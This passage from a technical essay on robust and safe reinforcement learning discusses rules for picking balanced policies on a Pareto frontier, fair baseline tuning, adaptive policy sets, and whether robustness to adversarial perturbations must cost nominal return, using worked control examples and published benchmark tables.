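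The farthest-point rule is also a weighted sum. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2026), in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*, explain that its weights come from the direction of the line between the frontier's two ends. Here that line drops 1.618 in W while N rises by 0.382, so the rule treats one unit of N as worth 4.24 units of W. This exchange rate comes from where the frontier happens to end rather than from anyone's choice.

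Changing the units of an axis affects only the equal-weights rule. If the worst-case disturbance had a quarter of the power, every W would shrink to a quarter of its value, and equal weights would pick k = 0.80 instead of 1. The farthest point would not change because the curve and the line stretch together, and the equal-loss gain would not change because percentages don't depend on units. Moving the zero point of an axis affects only the equal-loss rule. Adding 1 to every nominal cost, for example, shifts the equal-loss gain to 0.92. The equal-loss rule is therefore risky for returns, whose zero point is often arbitrary.

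The farthest-point and equal-loss rules both depend on the ends of the frontier. If the sweep had stopped at k = 0.9, the farthest point would move from 0.796 to 0.751 and the equal-loss gain from 0.894 to 0.840. Equal weights would pick 0.9, but only because the sweep included nothing closer to 1. A researcher can therefore change which policy counts as "balanced" by adding or dropping settings at the edge of the sweep, without retraining the policy.

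With three axes, the line between the ends becomes a plane, and badly placed ends can cause larger errors. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp computed the farthest point for a heating and ventilation controller with three objectives. Two of the three weights were negative, which rewards worse results on those objectives, and the resulting "knee" was a dominated solution. They then replaced the ends with points that exclude extreme trade-offs, where a tiny gain on one objective requires a huge loss on another. All the weights became positive, and the new farthest point was a sensible compromise. Only 186 of the 1,520 solutions sampled on the original frontier lay within the new range.

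The word "knee" has several definitions. *Evolving Neural Solvers for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the distance from the line or plane. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) describes the knee as the point of greatest curvature but locates it by distance, which is a different criterion. When both axes of the control example are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the curvature is greatest near k = 0.75. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) uses the gain on one axis per unit lost on another, and selects the point where the largest such ratio is smallest. That point is k = 1 on the original axes and k = 0.796 on the scaled ones.

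Another option is the centre of the frontier, near the line joining the point with the best value on every axis to the point with the worst. With two axes, rescaling doesn't change where a continuous frontier crosses this line. In the control example, it crosses at k = 0.82. With three axes, the frontier may miss the line, and the nearest point can then depend on the units. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (2018) gives an example in which the nearest point is (0.5, 0.55, 0.5), but multiplying two of the axes by 3 makes the point originally at (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) the nearest.

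### Choosing by a limit, a probability or regret

All of these rules use only the shape of the plot. An operator usually also knows something about the task, and a rule based on that knowledge is easier to defend.

The simplest way to decide whether a method is balanced is to apply the cost limit first and then compare returns. This suits tasks in which a regulator or a physical boundary sets the limit, and it doesn't require deciding how much return a given amount of safety is worth. A penalty on cost can't replace the limit, because it doesn't guarantee that the limit is met, as *HASARD* (2025) found when it treated cost as negative reward in a benchmark where agents act from camera images. The limit should apply to worst-case cost because the best policy under a nominal limit is often already at that limit, as Liu and colleagues proved.

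A limit on safety violations also doesn't settle the choice between nominal and worst-case return. In the control problem, allowing input violations on at most 1% of steps still leaves a choice of gains from 0.618 to about 0.75.

An estimate of how often attacks happen can settle it. If the worst disturbance occurs in a fraction p of episodes and nothing disturbs the rest, the average return is

(1 − p) J(π) + p J_wc(π)

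The weights in this sum depend on p, the fraction of the time attacks are expected, so each of the three definitions of balance implies a value of p. If noise and attacks have equal power in the control problem, the equal-weights gain is optimal for p = 50%, the equal-loss gain for p = 34%, and the farthest point for p = 19%. The best gain is 0.72 at p = 10% and 0.63 at p = 1%. An operator who expects attacks 1% of the time but deploys the equal-weights controller does about 22% worse than with the best gain.

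Published results show the same dependence. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested PA-ATLA and another robust training method, WocaR, on HalfCheetah. WocaR uses an estimate of the worst-case value during training and needs no separate adversary. The "attacked" column gives the lowest return over four kinds of attack.

| Method | No attack | Attacked | Average at p = 20% | Average at p = 50% |
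|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 3,840 | 5,799 | 5,065 |
| WocaR | 6,032 | 4,269 | 5,679 | 5,151 |

PA-ATLA is the better choice if attacks affect fewer than 37% of episodes, and WocaR is better above that. Neither method is more balanced in a way that would help an operator who doesn't know whether the attack rate will be above or below 37%.

Liu, Deng and colleagues argue that p is probably low because an attacker must first get past protected sensors and a near-optimal attack is hard to learn. But p can depend on the policy, since an attacker who can see which robots are fragile may attack those more often. Using a single p for all policies then favours the fragile ones. When p is this uncertain, it's better to report the range of p over which each policy performs best than to pick a value.

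The regret rule can be applied without knowing the probability of each condition. A policy's regret under one condition is the best return any policy could get there minus its own return, and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the best possible return is 100 in a storm and 500 in calm weather. Policy P returns 100 in the storm and 300 in calm weather, while Q returns 95 and 500. The worst-case rule picks P because its lowest return is 5 points higher than Q's. The regret rule picks Q because its largest regret is 5, compared with 200 for P.

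In the control problem, the regret rule can also reject the controller with the best worst case. At k = 1, the cost is 2 against either a constant or an alternating push. A gain chosen only for the constant push could lower the cost to about 1.25, and one chosen only for the alternating push could lower it to about 0.25, so the regrets at k = 1 are about 0.75 and 1.75. If random noise and these two pushes are the only conditions, the largest regret is smallest at k = 0.86, where it is about 1.10 for both pushes.

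Regret is hard to measure because it requires finding the best policy for every condition. In a neural benchmark this takes extra training runs, and if those runs fall short of the best policy, every regret looks too small. Training for low regret is also difficult. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the largest regret of a whole episode can't be built up from the largest regrets of its parts, so standard methods such as Q-learning lose their theoretical basis. It optimizes approximations instead. Regret works best for choosing among finished policies under a short list of conditions.

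### A method is a curve

These rules pick a policy. Judging a training method means comparing whole sweeps, and the curves often cross. Here are two invented methods, with the best worst-case return that each achieves at or below each limit on worst-case cost:

| Cost limit | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 210 | 240 |
| 10 | 260 | 260 |
| 25 | 330 | 290 |
| 50 | 360 | 310 |

Y is better below a limit of 10 and X is better above it, so neither is better overall. A summary score such as hypervolume would produce a winner only by weighting some limits more than others. The useful result is the crossing point and its uncertainty.

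Many papers instead compare a single point with another point or with a curve. Suppose that a new method, Z, produces a policy with a return of 280 and a cost of 20, and this is compared with X's policy at 330 and 25. Neither policy dominates the other, which makes Z look like a fair alternative even if X's sweep also contains a policy with a return of 310 and a cost of 20. That policy would dominate Z's, and raising X's penalty on cost would have been enough to find it. If Z's policy had returned 340 at a cost of 20, it would have beaten X's sweep there. That would be evidence in Z's favour, but it wouldn't show which method is better under a cost limit of 5.

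Some methods produce a curve from one training run. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model that takes its target return and cost as inputs, so the operator can change the cost limit after training. Such a model should be tested at many targets. If the method it is compared with needs a new run for every point, the comparison should either give both methods the same total computation or report how much each used.

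### Baselines tuned as carefully as the new method

A fixed penalty weight is the obvious baseline for any method meant to improve the trade-off, but a poorly chosen weight can easily make this baseline look bad. The right weight changes from task to task. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reduced the cost of falling into a hole in a grid world and found that similar behaviour then required a larger penalty weight. A weight copied from another paper may therefore be far from the best one.

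*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compares a controller that learns its penalty weights with controllers whose weights are fixed. It reports distinctly better performance for the learned weights and many violations for fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2, but those two weights may have been too small. In Spoor and colleagues' sweep on Point-Goal, the best of 25 fixed weights at a cost limit of 10 was 4.67, and it did about as well as a weight adjusted by gradient ascent. The self-adjusting weight is still worth using because it saves computation, needing one setting instead of 25, but it did not produce a better frontier.

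The most thorough test of this kind comes from supervised learning. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) examined algorithms designed to reduce conflict between the tasks that one network learns. For translation from English into French and Chinese, they traced a frontier by training 54 models on plain weighted sums of the task losses, one for each combination of nine weightings and six learning rates. The specialized algorithms all landed on that frontier. Most of these algorithms adjust the task weights during training, but in most runs the weights barely moved.

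The algorithms had seemed to differ because each reached a different part of the same curve. MGDA beat GradNorm and PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score, but lost to both when the weights were equal. A well-chosen weighted sum was at least as good in every case.

Tuning over only a few values adds another source of error. Xin and colleagues repeatedly simulated a search over three learning rates, each ten times the last, and shifted the starting value each time. The best result varied six to seven times as much between searches as between seeds. Error bars computed from seeds alone can therefore greatly understate the uncertainty about whether a new method beats a lightly tuned baseline.

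Selection favoured the weighted sums in their comparison, because the weighted sums had 54 chances to reach the frontier, while an algorithm with no settings of its own had six. However, some of the specialized algorithms more than halved the training speed, and using that computation for a larger network improved the whole frontier. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several other large studies in which weighted sums did as well or better, and also identifies finding the weights as the computationally demanding part.

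The result may not carry over to robust control. Xin and colleagues leave reinforcement learning as an open question, and a weighted sum can't find policies where the frontier bends inward. On a test problem with such a frontier, *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) ran weighted sums 100 times and got only the extreme solutions. Worst-case return and cost can produce frontiers of this shape, so a specialized method could do better there. To show that it does, a paper needs to report a policy that lies above everything in a well-tuned sweep, including mixtures of the sweep's policies.

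The computing budget can also change the ranking. *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (2026) compared search methods on software-engineering problems, 81 of which had several objectives. Most methods tied, the best one depended on the budget, and multi-objective search needed about five times the budget of the best single-objective method to match it. Comparing methods at a single budget can therefore favour one that learns fast over one that ends up better.

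*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to describe a baseline properly. It tests eight fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on a fixed set of training tasks. The upper bound is the largest weight up to which the average return stays above 75% of the return with no penalty. From the weights up to that bound, it excludes any whose return is clearly lower than with no penalty, then picks the one with the fewest violations. The bound was 1 in one environment and 30 in two others. Readers can repeat this selection even if they disagree with the 75% threshold.

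### Policies that adapt during use

An operator who can't predict the attacks might keep several policies and switch between them. Liu, Deng and colleagues built such a system, called PROTECTED. It trains a small set of policies in advance and learns during use which one works best.

PROTECTED uses a different definition of "dominated" from the one used so far. Each possible attacker is an axis, and a policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. For example, if three policies return (400, 250), (250, 400) and (300, 300) against two attackers, no policy beats another against both. But an even mixture of the first two returns (325, 325), so the third is dominated and PROTECTED can leave it out.

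Training adds one policy at a time. The new policy and an attacker train together to widen the gap between the new policy's return and the best return the existing set can get against that attacker. Training then favors attackers that expose situations the set handles badly compared with what is possible, so the objective is closer to regret than to the worst case. Some problems need an enormous set, but in the experiments five policies were enough, and three did almost as well.

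During use, the system draws a policy at random before each episode and observes its return. It then raises the probability of policies that have done well, using a standard algorithm called EXP3. With K policies, T episodes and a maximum return of H, the average shortfall from the best single policy in the set is at most

2H √(K ln K / T)

With five policies and 800 episodes, this is 20% of the maximum return, and reducing it to 2% takes 80,000 episodes. In practice the system was much faster, finding the best policy within 800 episodes against each fixed attacker tested on Ant.

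The table gives the return without an attack and then the lowest return over four kinds of attack. The "adaptive baseline" applies the same switching algorithm to three policies from older methods, including PA-ATLA and WocaR.

| Task | WocaR | Adaptive baseline | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616, 2,390 | 3,624, 2,442 | 3,652, 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156, 2,722 | 4,193, 3,158 | 6,319, 5,803 |
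| HalfCheetah | 6,032, 4,269 | 6,294, 4,328 | 7,095, 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596, 3,164 | 5,617, 3,246 | 5,769, 4,312 |

PROTECTED has the highest values throughout. The adaptive baseline is the right comparison because it gets the same feedback, and PROTECTED's return under attack is clearly higher than the baseline's on Walker2d and Ant. On Hopper and HalfCheetah the lead is under 90 points, with standard deviations of about 700 over 50 episodes, so it could be chance. The size of the Walker2d lead is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives PROTECTED's median return under the strongest attack as 4,239 instead of 5,803. PROTECTED also took about twice as long to train as the older methods, and none of them got the extra time.

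Plotting such a system is harder than plotting a policy. Take an invented set of two policies, A and B:

| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 100 |
| B | 400 | 300 |
| Adaptive system, first episode | 450 | 200 |
| Adaptive system, after settling | 500 | 300 |

After settling, the system beats both policies and every fixed mixture of them because it uses information that a fixed policy doesn't have. But a dot at (500, 300) leaves out the episodes the system needed to settle, and it is accurate only if conditions stay the same. If attacks hit a random half of the episodes, past returns don't help predict whether the next one will be attacked. The best the system can do then is settle on B and average 350, which is less than the 400 you would get by averaging the dot's two returns.

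A fair plot would therefore show the first-episode point and the settled point, joined by a line labelled with the number of episodes between them. Attacks that switch on and off need a separate result. In tests of such attacks on Ant by Liu, Deng and colleagues, PROTECTED had a higher average return than the older methods at every switching rate. The attacker must also target the whole set, because an attack designed for A alone would look harmless as soon as the system moved to B.

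Safety cost needs even more care, because the system learns by trying policies that may be unsafe. If A has a cost of 80 under attack, B has a cost of 5 and the limit is 10, the system can use A in at most one attacked episode in 15, but it starts by using A in half of them. PROTECTED's experiments measured only return, so they don't show whether this kind of adaptation can stay within a safety limit. The safety axis for an adaptive system should include every episode, starting with the first.

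### What a paper must report

To let readers check a claim that a method is balanced, a paper needs to give:

- the perturbation set, budget, attacks and amount of search behind each worst-case value, and for adaptive systems the number of episodes and the feedback received;
- the cost limit, and whether it applies to nominal or worst-case cost;
- the rule that defines balance, with any weights, scaling, end points or attack probability, fixed before the final tests;
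- the settings tried for every method, including the baselines, with the rule for selecting among them and the total computation;
- results for each seed at every setting, including dominated and failed runs;
- the range of cost limits and attack probabilities over which the method beats a tuned sweep of the baseline.

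## Whether a sloping frontier proves that robustness has a price

A frontier slopes when every policy on it with a higher worst-case return has a lower nominal return. The slope doesn't prove that robustness in that task requires giving up nominal return, because the frontier contains only policies that somebody trained, and a policy that nobody has trained might be better on both returns. One such policy would be enough to refute the claim, so proving it means ruling out every policy in the class.

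The price of full robustness is

max J(π) over all policies − max J(π) over the policies with the best worst-case return

A sweep can fall short of either maximum, so the gap it measures may be too large or too small.

### The same task with and without a price

A policy sees a traffic light that is red or green with equal probability. It earns 1 for going at green or stopping at red, and 0 otherwise. An adversary can make either colour look like the other. Let p be the probability that the policy goes when it sees green, and q the probability that it goes when it sees red, where p ≥ q. The nominal return is (1 + p − q)/2. The most harmful adversary always shows the wrong colour, so the worst-case return is (1 − p + q)/2.

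A policy's nominal return and its return under attack always add up to 1. A policy that follows the light earns 1 normally and 0 under attack, while one that ignores the light earns 0.5 either way. No training method can produce a policy above the line between these two points, so full robustness lowers nominal return from 1 to 0.5.

Suppose that the adversary can only dim the light. Following the light then earns 1 with or without an attack, so the frontier is a single point. A second sensor that the adversary cannot reach would have the same effect. The nominal return that must be given up for robustness therefore depends on the task, the perturbation set and what the policy can observe. Even where none must be given up, a group of badly trained policies could still trace a slope.

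### Rival explanations

| Explanation for the slope | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training gets stuck | Restart it from the standard policy and from other methods' policies | Some runs end up better on both returns |
| Too little training | Train both kinds of policy for much longer | The gap keeps shrinking |
| The network is too small | Widen the network and change nothing else | The gap shrinks with width but not with longer training |
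| Slack in the worst-case objective | Raise nominal return while holding worst-case return where it is | Nominal return rises |
| The perturbation set is too large | Repeat the sweep with disturbances as large as those measured in use | The slope flattens or disappears |
| A real conflict in the task | Compute or bound what any policy can achieve | The bound excludes a policy that is best on both |

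One check that needs no new training is to run the standard policy under the attacks used to train the robust policy. If the standard policy gets a higher return than the robust policy under those attacks, robust training has failed at its objective, and comparing the two policies doesn't show whether the task itself forces a trade-off between robustness and nominal return.

Low returns can result from too small a network or from poor training, and imitation helps to tell which. If a small network can be trained to copy a large network's better policy and match its returns, the small network had enough capacity, and its original training caused the lower returns.

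Unlike the other explanations for a sloping frontier, an oversized perturbation set creates a real trade-off between robustness and nominal return, but one that is irrelevant to an operator who will never meet disturbances that large. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, trained simulated robots while mixing an adversary's action, with weight α, into the policy's own. At α = 0.2, returns in the training environment fell significantly on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while at α = 0.01 they stayed at the level of standard training. The policies trained at α = 0.2 were mostly more robust to changes in the robot's mass.

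This suggests that robustness to a larger perturbation set requires giving up more return. However, return did not fall steadily as α rose, and Liu, Kuang and Wang warn that strong perturbations can also make training unstable, so some of the loss may come from failed training. It would help to test the α = 0.01 policies under the α = 0.2 adversary. If they did at least as well there as the policies trained at 0.2, the stronger training would have lowered return without improving robustness to that adversary.

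### Slack in worst-case training

Several policies can share the best worst-case return and still differ in nominal return. The one-variable control problem gives an exact example if the adversary corrupts the sensor instead of pushing the state. The controller reads x + e, where e is the sensor error, and applies u = −k(x + e). With the random noise left out, the score for each gain k is the largest ratio of average cost to the power of e.

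A constant error of size d moves the state to −d and leaves the input at zero, so the ratio is 1 for every gain. An error that alternates in sign gives a ratio of 5k²/(2 − k)². The worst frequency is always that of one of these two errors, so the worst-case ratio is the larger of 1 and 5k²/(2 − k)². It equals 1 for every gain up to 0.618 and increases with the gain beyond that.

The gain k = 0.618 is also the nominal optimum, so among fixed gains, robustness to sensor errors does not increase nominal cost. But k = 0.4 has the same worst-case ratio and a nominal cost of 1.813 instead of 1.618. A method that considers only the worst case could therefore return a controller with a 12% higher nominal cost and no extra robustness.

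Grand-Clément proves the general result for a finite list of possible models, treating the return under each model as an axis. Every policy with the best worst-case return is weakly Pareto optimal, since a policy that was better under every model would have a better worst case. Among these policies, one with the highest total return over all the models is fully Pareto optimal. No policy can dominate it, because a dominating policy would also have the best worst-case return and would have a higher total. Other policies with the best worst-case return may not be fully Pareto optimal.

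*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of tie-break and gives an algorithm for it. Its example has two states, and only the second gives a reward. In the first state, the first action reaches the second state with probability ξ and the second action does so with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so the agent never reaches the second state and every policy earns zero, which makes all policies worst-case optimal. But at ξ = 0.1, with a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the first action earns 1.41 and always taking the second earns 2.47.

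An "optimal robust best-effort" policy has the best worst-case return, and no other policy does at least as well under every possible model and better under at least one. Abate and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists if the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others, and they compute it with little more computation than the standard robust algorithm needs. They motivate it with a drone in uncertain wind, since the wind's direction doesn't depend on what would harm the drone.

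A best-effort policy can still be dominated on a plot of nominal and worst-case return. Suppose that policy X returns 5, 1 and 4 under three models, policy Y returns 6, 1 and 3, and the first model is the nominal one. Y does better under the first model and X does better under the third, so both can be best-effort. Their worst cases are equal and Y has the higher nominal return, so Y dominates X on the plot. Nominal return is therefore the right tie-break between policies with equal worst cases on such a plot. Neural policies rarely tie exactly, so in practice a researcher would train for nominal return while keeping worst-case return within a small tolerance of the best value reached.

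### When the best policy is also robust

In 2020 Huan Zhang and colleagues showed that, under attacks on observations, there may be no single policy with the best worst-case return from every state. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Li, Lv and colleagues describe that result as a sign that robustness and nominal return may conflict, then argue that in most practical tasks the conflict comes from training.

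*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) assumes that small perturbations of a state leave the best action unchanged, and proves that the ordinary optimal policy is then also the optimal robust policy. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) develops this setting as the "intrinsic state-adversarial" Markov decision process, whose perturbation set contains only false observations that have the same best action as the true state.

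The result follows almost directly from the assumption. If the optimal policy chooses the right action under every permitted false observation, an attack doesn't change what it does, so its worst-case return equals its nominal return. No policy has a higher nominal return, and a policy's worst-case return can't exceed its nominal return, so the optimal policy is best on both axes.

The assumption is plausible for a game with a few discrete actions, where most small changes to the screen don't affect the best move. It fails for the traffic light when the adversary can swap the colours. It also fails almost everywhere in continuous control, where the best action usually shifts a little whenever the state does. In the one-variable problem, any sensor error changes the action that the best gain produces. The sensor example still had no trade-off, so the assumption is sufficient but not necessary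 for avoiding one, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a trade-off exists when the assumption fails.

The 2024 paper also offers a reason why ordinary value-based training gives fragile policies even when the assumption holds. Standard methods keep the average error in their value estimates small, which allows large errors in a few states that an adversary can exploit. The paper proves that the largest error must also be small, and trains its networks on an approximation of that objective.

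### How an adversary can trap training

Li, Lv and colleagues give a different explanation for methods that follow the gradient of return. Standard and worst-case training are both guaranteed only to approach a point where the gradient is zero, which may be a local optimum. They argue that the strongest adversary creates many more bad local optima.

Their example has two states and two actions, and the adversary can make either state look like the other. The returns below are averages over the two starting states.

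| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Second | First | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Second | Second | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| First | Second | −2.09 | −2.09 |

The policy that always takes the first action is best on both axes, so robustness doesn't require giving up nominal return. If training starts from the policy that always takes the second action, standard training can switch to the first action in state 2, which raises the return to 0.22, and then switch in state 1 as well. Worst-case training cannot take that route, because after the first switch the adversary can swap the two observations and cut the return to −2.09.

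Raising the probability of the first action equally in both states doesn't work either. The return falls to about −0.94 before it recovers, and it exceeds −0.65 only once the probability is above about 63%. A method that takes only small steps that increase the return therefore stays at −0.65. In this problem, about a third of all starting policies lead to this point.

### What a weaker training adversary achieved

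BARPO, the method that Li, Lv and colleagues propose, replaces the strongest adversary during training with one that picks, at each state, the false observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, much like the maximum action difference attack. BARPO then updates the policy to earn more return under that observation. This adversary never lowers the return more than the strongest one does, so the traps are shallower. The full version, BARPO "with guidance", adds the ordinary training objective and weights the robust part by κ.

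The table lists nominal return and then the lowest return over six attacks.

| Task | Standard | Strongest adversary | BARPO without guidance | BARPO with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081, 79 | 2,101, 1,001 | 3,675, 1,037 | 3,684, 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662, 336 | 2,095, 1,270 | 4,287, 3,473 | 4,732, 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048, −213 | 1,412, 1,079 | 3,619, 3,337 | 4,837, 3,181 |
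| Ant | 5,381, −3,107 | 1,709, 1,648 | 3,647, 2,659 | 5,024, 2,825 |

Comparing only the first two methods would have shown a steep trade-off on every task, with robust training losing between 32% and 72% of nominal return. Both versions of BARPO beat training against the strongest adversary on both axes in all four tasks, so robustness did not require most of that loss. On HalfCheetah, adding the ordinary objective to training against the strongest adversary was enough to bring nominal return back to 4,997 with about the same worst-case return.

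Training failed even more clearly on Humanoid, a simulated human body with 17 action dimensions. Training against the strongest adversary gave a nominal return of 551 and a lowest return of 522 over four attacks, while standard training gave 5,227 and 910. The robust method did worse than the standard one even under attack, where it was meant to do better. BARPO had a nominal return of 6,615 and a lowest return of 6,031.

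These results are good evidence that training against the strongest adversary works badly. They are weaker evidence for the trap explanation, because a gentler adversary could help for other reasons, such as less noisy updates. A direct test would start from a BARPO policy and continue training against the strongest adversary. If worst-case return stayed well above the level reached by training against that adversary from scratch, the training objective itself could not explain why the original runs had such low returns.

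A slope remains within BARPO's own sweep of κ:

| Task | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.3 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,151, 959 | 3,684, 1,340 | 3,636, 1,083 |
| Walker2d | 4,672, 1,615 | 4,732, 2,669 | 4,401, 3,254 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,133, 749 | 4,837, 3,181 | 3,843, 3,436 |
| Ant | 5,596, 439 | 5,557, 1,413 | 5,024, 2,825 |

On Hopper, one setting of κ gives higher nominal and worst-case return than the other two. On HalfCheetah and Ant, each increase in κ lowers nominal return and raises worst-case return, as does the last increase on Walker2d. In every task, at least one setting also beats standard training on both measures, which suggests that a moderate amount of robustness may not reduce nominal return there. However, on three of the tasks the largest lead in nominal return is only 70 to 215, and each figure comes from one policy, the median of 17 training runs. Standard training also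 had no comparable setting to vary, so it had no range of results from which to pick the best.

The paper's experiments don't show what causes the remaining slope. Li, Lv and colleagues varied how precisely the training attack searched and found little consistent effect, so an imprecise search is an unlikely cause. The network could be too small, since all the agents used the same small architecture. The agents may also have had too little training against the full attack, which reached its full size only after about three-quarters of training. Nominal return and robustness may also really conflict, because these robots have continuous actions and the attacks use a fixed budget, so nothing ensures that the best action stays the same under attack.

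### Robust training that raised nominal performance

If robust training produces a higher nominal return than standard training, the standard policy did not maximize nominal return. On Humanoid, BARPO's nominal return was 27% higher than that of standard training, so standard training fell short of the optimum by at least that much.

Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, trained a simulated lunar lander while an adversary altered its engine commands. They limited the alterations in two ways, called ℓ1 and ℓ2. The ℓ1 limit tends to concentrate the change in one engine command, and the ℓ2 limit spreads it out.

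| Agent | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ1 attack | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Trained against ℓ1 | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Standard, ℓ2 attack | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| Trained against ℓ2 | 1.74 | 2.00 |

The paper concludes that adversarial training sometimes improved performance without an attack, but in these averages the ℓ1 agent only tied the standard agent and the ℓ2 agent did worse. The ℓ1 agent under attack did score higher than the standard agent without an attack, 2.39 against 2.21, but the difference is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.74.

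If the lead is real, the standard agent was not optimal. The attack calculates its changes from the agent's own network, so the agent and the attack together form another controller, and that controller earned 2.39 in an otherwise ordinary environment. A clean landing with the engines off scores between 2.5 and 3.0, so an average of 2.21 also leaves room for improvement. Tan and colleagues suggest that the adversary pushed the agent into trajectories that standard training never explored. Training the standard agent with the same amount of random action noise would test whether exploration alone explains the gain.

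With several controllers, robustness can improve nominal performance even when every controller is well trained. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) studies systems in which each player has its own costs. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can lower its cost by changing its policy alone. Here, each player instead prepares for an imaginary adversary that replaces the other players' actions but is penalized for deviating from them. A very large penalty recovers the Nash equilibrium, and a smaller one makes the players more cautious. In some of the paper's examples, which cover vehicle platoons, inventory and networks, this caution improved individual nominal performance or total welfare, which the paper calls a "free lunch".

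A one-step game shows how that can happen. The state starts at 1, and two players add inputs u₁ and u₂. Each player's cost is the square of its own input plus the square of the final state. At the Nash equilibrium, each player chooses −1/3 and has a cost of 0.222, because each relies partly on the other to reduce the state. If they cooperated, each would choose −0.4 and have a cost of 0.200.

Now let each player fear that the other will deviate by some amount e, with a penalty of me² on the adversary. The player's worst-case cost is its squared input plus m/(m − 1) times the square of the expected final state. With m = 2 that multiplier is 2, each player chooses −0.4, and both have the cooperative cost of 0.200, because the caution offsets the shirking. Too much caution raises the cost, and as m falls towards 1 each player's input approaches −0.5 and its cost 0.25. For any m above 7/6, both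 players still have a lower cost than at the Nash equilibrium. This is consistent with the rule for a single controller, because a Nash equilibrium need not be the best joint outcome.

### Where the price is proven

Some trade-offs between robustness and nominal performance would exist even with perfect training. Lee and colleagues' lower bound guarantees a loss of nominal performance in the linear systems it covers. The trade-offs for robustness to pushes in the one-variable problem and for full robustness in the chemical-reactor model come from exact or near-exact optima, so better training cannot remove them.

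Safety limits can also make a loss of nominal return provably unavoidable. If the best feasible policies sit exactly at the cost limit, as in the theorem of Liu, Guo and colleagues, and some disturbance in the perturbation set raises the cost of all of them, then none can meet the limit in the worst case. Any policy that does meet it must have a lower nominal return. The theorem doesn't quantify this loss. On Car-Circle, ADV-PPOL(MR) gave up 39% of nominal return, and only a better policy or a tighter bound could show how much of that was necessary.
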